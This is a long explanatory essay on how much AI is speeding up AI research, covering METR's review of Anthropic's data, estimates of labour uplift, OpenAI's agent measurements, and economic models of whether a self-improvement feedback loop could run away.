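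When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Models are also approaching full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks, so small differences in score have to represent large differences in ability.

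The acceleration is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone would fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no change of pace before or after. The unreleased models rule that out, but a jump combined with faster growth is still possible. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that one jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate matched the points quite well. The distinction matters because faster growth can continue, unlike a one-time jump from a new, larger kind of model.

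METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its share is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and it persuaded them to move their forecasts much earlier.

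Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors. According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain about how to interpret it.

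The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement. METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. According to Mowshowitz, its staff had not expected a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they expected to.

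METR measured people doing research faster with AI's help, and did not find that Claude is building its own successors. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. However, METR's analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

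### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. The company must see, or expect to see, capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing AI research rather than extra compute or other inputs.

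In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a sizeable speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above twofold plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged that they might already have crossed the threshold.

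In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

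This is a forecast by people who have seen the redacted data, so it deserves some weight, but it isn't a second measurement. Anthropic also has mixed incentives. A company about to sell shares has reason to make its progress look fast, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down.

### Why a large uplift gives a smaller acceleration

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers do their own work because of AI. It is usually much larger than the acceleration of progress, which is how many times faster the models improve as a result.

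Imagine a ten-week research project. The researchers spend four weeks writing code, three weeks reading, thinking and discussing results, and three weeks waiting for experiments to run. Now suppose that AI makes the coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else.

| Part of the work | Before | With AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 4 weeks | half a week | 8× |
| All of the researchers' own work | 7 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 2× |
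| The whole project, including waiting | 10 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 1.5× |

Even if the coding took no time, the project would still need six weeks. Progress also comes from more training compute, not only from better methods. If each contributes half, and faster coding doesn't speed up the growth of training compute, an eightfold speed-up in coding makes the models improve only about 1.3 times as fast as before.

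The factor of eight is plausible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That isn't quite the same as coding eight times as fast, because AI tends to use more lines for the same job and people ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps the schedule fixed. Researchers with more time can choose their experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before a run begins and stop runs that are going badly. Cotra allows for this with a standard formula from economics, called Cobb-Douglas, in which labour and experimental compute are about equally important:

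speed of software progress = √(labour uplift × experimental compute)

Experimental compute is measured here relative to its usual trend, so it equals 1 when it is on trend. In that case, a fourfold labour uplift doubles the speed of software progress.

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate. For models to improve twice as fast while training compute grows at its usual rate, software progress has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens that range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Squaring the wider range gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

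That would be enough to start the acceleration but not to sustain it. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Hiring more people used to make up for this, but Anthropic isn't hiring much faster than before, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it must now be about 10.

In Cotra's comparison, an uplift of 10 is as if everybody at Anthropic thought, read, talked and typed ten times faster, and so lived through ten working days for each day that passed outside. That is a bigger speedup than giving each researcher ten assistants, who would get in each other's way.

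Cotra finds some support for her figure in informal reports by Anthropic's staff of an uplift of about 12. The match is weak evidence, because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and the 12 comes from polls on the company's chat system, in which people picked an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their own work. METR itself treats those polls as very loose evidence.

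### Programmers misjudge their own speed

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers. They chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now appeared to cut the time tasks took by 18% for the original group and by 4% for the new one. Both results were also consistent with no effect or a slight slowdown.

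By then, however, the experiment was breaking down, because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long a task had taken.

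METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. The models in both trials are also out of date, so the trials can't show how much AI helps a researcher at Anthropic today. But the first trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them, and an emoji poll has no control group to correct for that.

There are other reasons to be cautious about self-reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, which can differ a great deal. A researcher who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of a day has worked dozens of times faster, but the chart may not have been needed.

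### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has published two reports on its own research, which describe what its agents do in more detail. According to the first, released on 6 September 2026, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day that a person worked in its research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns against reading this as a threefold speed-up, because the figure counts all running time, including time spent on useless experiments.

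In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

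The second report, from 18 November, shows how often the intern succeeds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the change over seven months:

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An intern who needed help with two out of three one-day assignments would be useful but would need a lot of supervision. Still, the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. Judging by how quickly their success rate falls as tasks get longer, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate doubled roughly every three to five months.

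That is close to the pace METR finds on its own tasks. It is also far faster than one doubling every 14 months, the slowest pace at which agents would, within Greene's lifetime, become able to do real work that takes a person a working year. This is evidence against Naam's suggestion that agents are improving much more slowly on real work, though he looked only at the months after June. The estimate is rough, because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the time a person would need, and its researchers may have learned which jobs to give the agents.

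Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for their agents. A company short of compute would be unlikely to allow that unless it found the work valuable. But spending, running time and lines of code are inputs to research, and they don't measure how much faster the models improve.

### Would you rather lose your AI or your colleagues?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings and wrote an explainer supporting them, but he changed his mind two weeks later. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that uplifts as large as Cotra's argument requires would have absurd consequences.

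He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It is much like Cotra's, except that labour counts for slightly more than compute:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Tadepalli tests an uplift of 7, which was enough to explain most of the acceleration in his earlier explainer. Since 7^0.55 is about 2.9, AI would make software progress about 2.9 times as fast. Anthropic would need almost eleven times as much experimental compute to get the same effect. It should therefore be willing to lose 91% of that compute before giving up its best AI.

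Extra researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so in this model it takes 49 times as many of them to match a team in which everyone works seven times as fast. Anthropic should therefore be willing to fire 98% of its researchers rather than lose a sevenfold speedup. To keep the twelvefold speedup that staff reported, it should be willing to give up more than 99% of them, or 95% of its experimental compute. Tadepalli suspects that hardly anyone at Anthropic would agree to such a trade.

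OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best current AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Under the same formula, both answers imply a labour uplift of about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that this would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%, and he expects the true effect to be only slightly larger.

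That figure understates AI's total contribution because it measures only the gain over GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, the total uplift would be nearly 2. The answers are also self-reports about a choice no researcher has had to make, and they come from a different company. But they have a clear advantage over the emoji polls because people had to weigh AI against something else they valued. Tadepalli adds that someone who readily reports being 12 times as productive would probably hesitate to say "1,100% more productive", which means the same thing.

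A defender of high uplifts could answer that the formula breaks down at such extremes. Perhaps a laboratory with 9% of its compute would stop making progress, however fast its researchers were, which would explain why nobody would accept the trade. The self-reports could then be accurate, but fast researchers would be a poor substitute for compute, so even a sevenfold uplift would produce less progress than Cotra's calculation assumes.

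### Experiments need compute too

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, as Tadepalli points out, not in experimental compute, which his and Cotra's calculations had both assumed was on trend. He thinks it has almost certainly grown faster. More productive researchers have more ideas worth testing, so a sensible company gives them more chips. He estimates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no further help from AI. In a second article, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli concludes that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%.

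Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might automate its own development, had taken nearly the opposite view. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) argues that labour grew faster while compute did not, yet progress still doubled. This would refute economists who hold that research can go no faster than its scarcest input. But the argument assumes that experimental compute stayed on trend, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't establish. Davidson also attributes part of the doubling to reinforcement learning, which temporarily made progress easier, whoever did the research.

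Cotra's formula shows how much depends on this. The table assumes, as before, that better methods and training compute each contribute half of normal progress. It ignores that ideas are getting harder to find, so its figures are somewhat too high.

| Labour uplift | Acceleration, experimental compute on trend | Acceleration, experimental compute at twice its trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
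| 1.3 (OpenAI researchers' trade-offs) | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 (Anthropic's polls) | 2.2 | 2.9 |

If Anthropic doubled its experimental compute relative to trend, METR's estimate of 1.9 would need a labour uplift of about 4 instead of 8, which is much easier to believe. But the two objections together can't explain all of METR's estimate. With an uplift of only 1.3, experimental compute would have to be six times its trend. A company that already used a fifth of its compute for experiments couldn't reach that even by devoting all of it to them, so it would have to buy far more chips than usual in a year when chips were scarce.

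So either the uplift at Anthropic is well above 1.3, or progress there has accelerated by less than 1.9. The second is quite possible. If the right figure for acceleration is the 1.4 that METR found with all developers included, an uplift of 1.3 and experimental compute at 2.5 times its trend would be enough to explain it. An uplift between 2 and 5 seems most likely, with AI's help alone making progress perhaps 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. Even the middle of that range would exceed the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected this year.

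Part of the dispute is about whether to attribute the extra progress to AI or to the shift of compute to experiments. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused the extra progress. But the two causes have very different implications for a forecast, because better models can keep raising labour uplift, while a company can shift compute to experiments only until it has none left to shift.

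Figures for Anthropic's experimental compute over the past two years would settle much of this question. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they divide their compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own division. METR has not verified that division. It had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment.

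Six months ago, Google DeepMind's best public model was clearly weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but its new Gemini models have largely caught up. This would be unexpected if better internal AI gave companies a decisive advantage in research, because those that fell behind should then stay behind. Tadepalli also says that Google's own measurements of research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that AI's speedup of research doesn't yet determine which company leads. The evidence is suggestive, but Google has more compute than either competitor, ideas spread quickly between companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have much stronger unreleased models.

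### Can AI labour replace missing compute?

Whatever help AI gives to research is already part of the recent pace of growth in time horizons, including the 3.6-month doubling time, so METR's assessment doesn't mean that this growth will now double again. The assessment instead affects estimates of how long that pace might last through a slowdown in compute.

Suppose that from 2030 compute grows only 1.34-fold a year instead of fourfold. Experimental compute would then fall to about a third of its old trend after one year and a ninth after two. By Cotra's formula, a labour uplift of 12 would keep software progress at or above its pre-AI speed for a little over two years, and an uplift of 1.3 would do so for about three months. Even an uplift of 12 would delay the slowdown only briefly if it stayed fixed, so AI labour can keep making up for the missing compute only if each generation of models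 raises the uplift further.

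## When a feedback loop runs away, and how soon

A loop in which AI builds better AI can run away, as I. J. Good expected, but it can also settle into steady growth or peter out. Economists use one equation for all three cases.

### One equation, three outcomes

Let A be the capability of the best AI. If more capable AI does better research, the simplest assumption is

rate of improvement = k × A^r

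The constant k sets the initial rate of improvement, and r sets how strongly that rate depends on the AI's current capability. When A doubles, the rate rises by a factor of 2^r, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase in A. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so growth continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period and the curve has a mathematical singularity.

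The date follows from adding up small steps. A small gain dA takes a time of dA / (kA^r), and the sum of these times from the starting level A0 to infinity is finite only if r is greater than 1:

t* = A0^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

If A0 is 1 and k is 1 per year, capability starts out growing fast enough to multiply by about 2.7 in a year, and the formula simplifies to 1/(r − 1) years.

| r | Capability after 10 years | Curve reaches infinity after |
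|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | never |
| 0.98 | 9,100 | never |
| 1 | 22,000 | never |
| 1.02 | 70,000 | 50 years |
| 1.1 | infinite | 10 years |
| 1.5 | infinite | 2 years |

Lowering r from 1.1 to 1.02 moves the date from well within Greene's remaining 15 years to beyond a 40-year-old's expected lifespan. The curve blows up within 15 years only if r is at least 1.07, but an r of 1.0125 is enough for it to blow up within a newborn's expected lifespan.

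Nobody can measure r precisely enough to distinguish 1 from 1.02. After ten years, capability would differ by a factor of about three between the two values, but published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than that for a single year.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The value of r depends on two things that slow down research of every kind. The economist Charles Jones included both in a model he published in 1995:

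rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the staff makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some newcomers repeat what others are doing or get in their way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of what already exists.

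With human researchers, A has an exponent below 1 whenever β is above zero, so a fixed staff can't keep up even exponential growth. Automation changes this because the size of the workforce then depends on A. If A measures how efficiently AI uses computer chips, doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With a fixed amount of compute C, the number of researchers is L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes

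rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ × C^λ is constant, it takes the place of k, and r = 1 + λ − β. The loop runs away if λ is greater than β, that is, if the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the work.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that this derivation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't. He considers it something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

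Many papers, including *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), use r for the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they can differ a lot. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 but the exponent is only 1.2, and a reader who confused them would expect infinity after two and a half years instead of five. From here on, r means the exponent, and "returns to research" means λ/β.

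### What the estimates show

When returns to research are above 1, doubling total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found returns of 0.825 for computer chess, the field with the best data. Their median estimates for other kinds of software were above 1, but they called these conclusions tentative.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.2, but the wider of the other two intervals starts at 0.38.

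They also measured effort by the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute, and their figures give returns of about 0.96. Neither measure is good, because counting papers about language misses ideas that came from computer vision, and counting OpenAI's resources misses what its staff learned from universities.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast progress would become under the central estimates. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39. They assume that AI has fully automated the research and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, about as long as it does now. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes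 about five weeks. The equation would then produce infinitely many more doublings within the next two months, so it must fail around then.

A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, while Jones included λ to account for the opposite. If λ is 1 and the returns to research stay the same, r falls to 1.28 and the curve reaches infinity after about 26 months instead of 19. It could matter more that the data come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips.

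Karthik Tadepalli's newest estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. He points out that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore requires AI to become both more efficient, so that the same chips do more research, and more capable, so that it can do a larger share of the tasks. Under his assumption about how much lagging tasks hold back research, unlimited AI labour could raise research capacity only about sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%.

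Each condition has its own returns, and both must exceed 1 for the loop to run away. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The loop runs away in 49% of his simulations. The outcome depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. The loop never runs away in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it does in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. He estimates both returns by dividing the growth of outputs by the growth of inputs, a shortcut that probably overstated the returns substantially when Erdil and colleagues tried it on chess.

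These estimates mostly concern a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that the loop would already be strong enough to keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift after a rise of 16 points, or about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated it. A twofold uplift would mean about 4% per point. The loop therefore seems too weak at present, though it has been getting stronger.

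They also expect "growth spurts", periods when AI rapidly improves one part of the process and then gets stuck on another. Suppose a model's computation is split equally between two steps, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that step, the total would fall only by half.

Taken together, the estimates put the chance of runaway software progress after full automation at around even, before allowing for a shortage of compute.

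### How much research can do without more experiments

Deriving r as 1 + λ − β assumes that research needs only researchers. But researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort and labour for one third. If compute is fixed, all their estimates of returns fall to a third of their size, which puts every one below 1.

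The result depends heavily on labour's share. Tadepalli tested claims about uplift using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has a weight of 0.55. The table uses the values from Chan and colleagues, including a first doubling of 4.5 months, to show how long ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take with fixed compute.

| Labour's share of research effort | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
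|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 | 24% shorter | 1.5 years |
| 72% | 1.00 | the same | 3.8 years |
| 55% (Greenblatt) | 0.76 | 18% longer | 9 years |
| 33% (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.46 | 46% longer | 35 years |

Even these fixed shares may be too optimistic, because they let extra labour make up for missing compute without limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by looking at how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. The strength of that response is the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more careful thinking can replace experiments, but if it is below 1, extra researchers eventually stop helping when compute is fixed.

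The estimate based on raw compute was 2.58, high enough to remove the bottleneck. When based instead on how many experiments close to the size of the largest models the same compute could run, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. If the second estimate is right, a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The study can't settle which count is right because it has only 27 data points and assumes that companies always used a third as much compute for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The important question is whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. They sometimes do, and AI researchers might get better at designing them, but many promising ideas have failed at scale.

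A moderate compute bottleneck would still allow a big acceleration. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers an elasticity of about 0.8, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold, or a year of progress in 12 days.

Compute doesn't have to stay fixed either. Better AI earns more money to buy chips, and it can help design them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such loops can strengthen one another. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. But this wider loop depends on factories and construction, so it can't run as fast as one that involves only software.

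### Each round takes time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI got slightly better every second and immediately used each gain to improve itself further. In practice, developers work in rounds, training a model, putting it to work and using the results to train the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and including it changes the conclusions a good deal.

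He first shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If the rate of improvement is A × log(A) instead of a power of A, a capability of 2 rises to about 7 after one year, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite on every date. This is a rare special case in the continuous equation, but it is normal when improvement comes in separate rounds. If every round takes six months, only a finite number can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are.

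An asymptote, a date on which the curve becomes infinite, requires the generation time itself to shrink towards zero. Suppose that the first round takes six months and each later round is 20% shorter:

6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

Infinitely many rounds would finish within 30 months, so total capability would be infinite even if each round added only one point. The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If the nth round took 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the length of each round would approach zero, but the total time would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote.

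Any minimum length removes the asymptote too. If no round can take less than a month, the first nine rounds take 26 months and after that there are twelve a year. If each round doubled capability, capability would then grow about 4,000-fold a year, which is finite but far too fast for anyone to follow. With a minimum of three months, growth would settle at 16-fold a year. The length of the shortest possible round therefore affects people much more than whether the curve has an asymptote.

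Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, though Anthropic's recent releases have come about every ten weeks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs and experiments, so the rounds could keep getting faster for a while. Developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one. Ord accepts that some loops, such as an agent rewriting the software around it, take only seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

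He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI replaced slow human steps, then continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off.

Chance also affects the date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, and more often as capability rises. This spreads out the dates but doesn't change the condition for running away. If each improvement adds 10% to capability, the paper's formulas, using the values from Chan and colleagues, give an average of 17 months and a standard deviation of about two months. If each improvement doubles capability, these become 19 months and seven months. The paper also confirms that a fixed delay before each improvement takes effect prevents the curve from reaching infinity.

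Their result on early warning is more worrying. An observer who saw every 10% improvement as it happened would need about 29 of them to tell acceleration from steady growth with 95% confidence. By then, capability would have risen about 16-fold, and roughly two thirds of the time to the asymptote would have passed. Real observers see much less. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove that a loop will run away, because r may change later.

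### Chollet's objection

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is implausible. He wrote that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so a better brain alone would soon reach the limits of its surroundings. He also argued that no single person could design a mind greater than their own, because such an invention takes a whole civilisation. Science already improves itself, he noted, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet in his view it advances at a roughly constant pace, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

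Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the following month that human brains do much better than other primates' brains in a huge range of environments, including some evolution never prepared them for, such as the Moon. The environment evidently leaves plenty of room for a better brain to make a difference. It is also less clear now that an AI would have to work alone, since thousands of copies can share results and use everything people have published.

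The argument from science is stronger, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Chollet describes β, the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which the estimates of returns to research already take into account. Discoveries have also done little to increase the number of scientists quickly, because a scientist takes about 25 years to raise and educate, whereas a company can copy a better AI researcher the same day.

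Whether progress is linear also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Ratings are logarithmic, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially over the same years. A logarithmic scale can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but a curve that reaches infinity in finite time will still do so on that scale.

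Chollet's objection holds up only in its claim that every self-improving system runs into bottlenecks outside itself. These include the need for compute, the length of training runs, and the need for feedback from the world. An AI can get feedback on a piece of code in minutes but may have to wait years for it in medicine.

### The population curve that ended in November

The best-known forecast of a mathematical singularity failed three weeks ago. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

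The curve had a reasonable mechanism behind it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size for most of human history, which corresponds to an r of 2. More people had more ideas, and the ideas helped to feed still more people. The forecast also did well for a long time:

| Year | Von Foerster's curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
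|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and by the late 1970s had fallen below the rate the curve required, but the curve's population totals stayed close to the actual ones until about 2000. The feedback loop broke because people who became richer chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer meant a faster-growing population. Even without that change, the curve could not have lasted, because people take decades to grow up and have children of their own.

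A curve that fitted two thousand years of data failed like this, so one fitted to a decade of AI progress deserves little trust near its asymptote. The case also suggests watching how long AI capability takes to double. If AI stopped running away, that time would stop getting shorter well before the level of capability looked disappointing. Although the population forecast failed, world population has still almost tripled since 1960.

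### A large jump is enough

A singularity in the ordinary sense only requires progress too fast for people to keep up with, and a finite burst could provide that. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that once AI has automated AI research, efficiency could still improve by a factor of a million to ten quadrillion before reaching effective limits. At a tenfold gain per year, roughly the recent growth rate of effective compute, that is 6 to 16 years' worth of progress. These limits are guesses, but even the lower one would allow a very large change if AI reached it in only a year or two.

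For a finite jump, k matters as much as r. Full automation would close the loop and, according to Chan and colleagues, replace a few thousand human researchers with the equivalent of at least several million. Even if labour makes up only a third of research effort, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies the total effort by ten. With the λ of 1.40 behind the earlier table, progress would be about 25 times as fast (10^1.4). The 35 years in the table's bottom row would shrink to about 1.4, although r would still be 0.46 and the loop would still be petering out.

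That calculation stretches Jones's model far beyond the range economists have tested. Some discoveries have to come one after another, so, as Ho and Whitfill point out, even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not finish the work in five minutes. If experiments are as indispensable as Whitfill and Wu's second result implies, the extra researchers might hardly help. Simulations with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) show a similarly wide range. In some, AI goes from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others it can't get there without more compute. Much depends on whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than good experiments become harder to find.

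A jump in efficiency might also be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, mathematics and code but slowly at work whose results are hard to check. Measures other than METR's time horizon could even reach infinity without much happening. For example, if an AI went from 99% to 100% reliable on a certain kind of task, its average time between failures would become infinite.

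These uncertainties mainly affect the expertise stage, the wait between a superhuman AI researcher and AI that matches the top experts at virtually everything. Nobody knows how much improvement that takes, but if it takes roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the stage lasts between one and ten years in most of the cases here, whether or not r is above 1. It would last for decades only if compute were the main constraint, its supply barely grew, and millions of AI researchers made little difference. In that case Greene would almost certainly not live to see the end of it, a 40-year-old might, and a child born this year would see it with years left to live.

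## What could hold things back outside AI research

The estimate of one to ten years for the expertise stage is based on the assumption that once AI is superhuman at AI research, more of that research will make it superhuman at medicine, law and everything else. Tadepalli points out that the AI Futures Project models this step as just another milestone of AI research. In such a model, any sign that AI research is speeding up is also a sign that AI will soon match the top experts in every field. People who expect a longer wait usually reject that link, because they think progress in other fields depends on data that an AI laboratory can't produce by itself.

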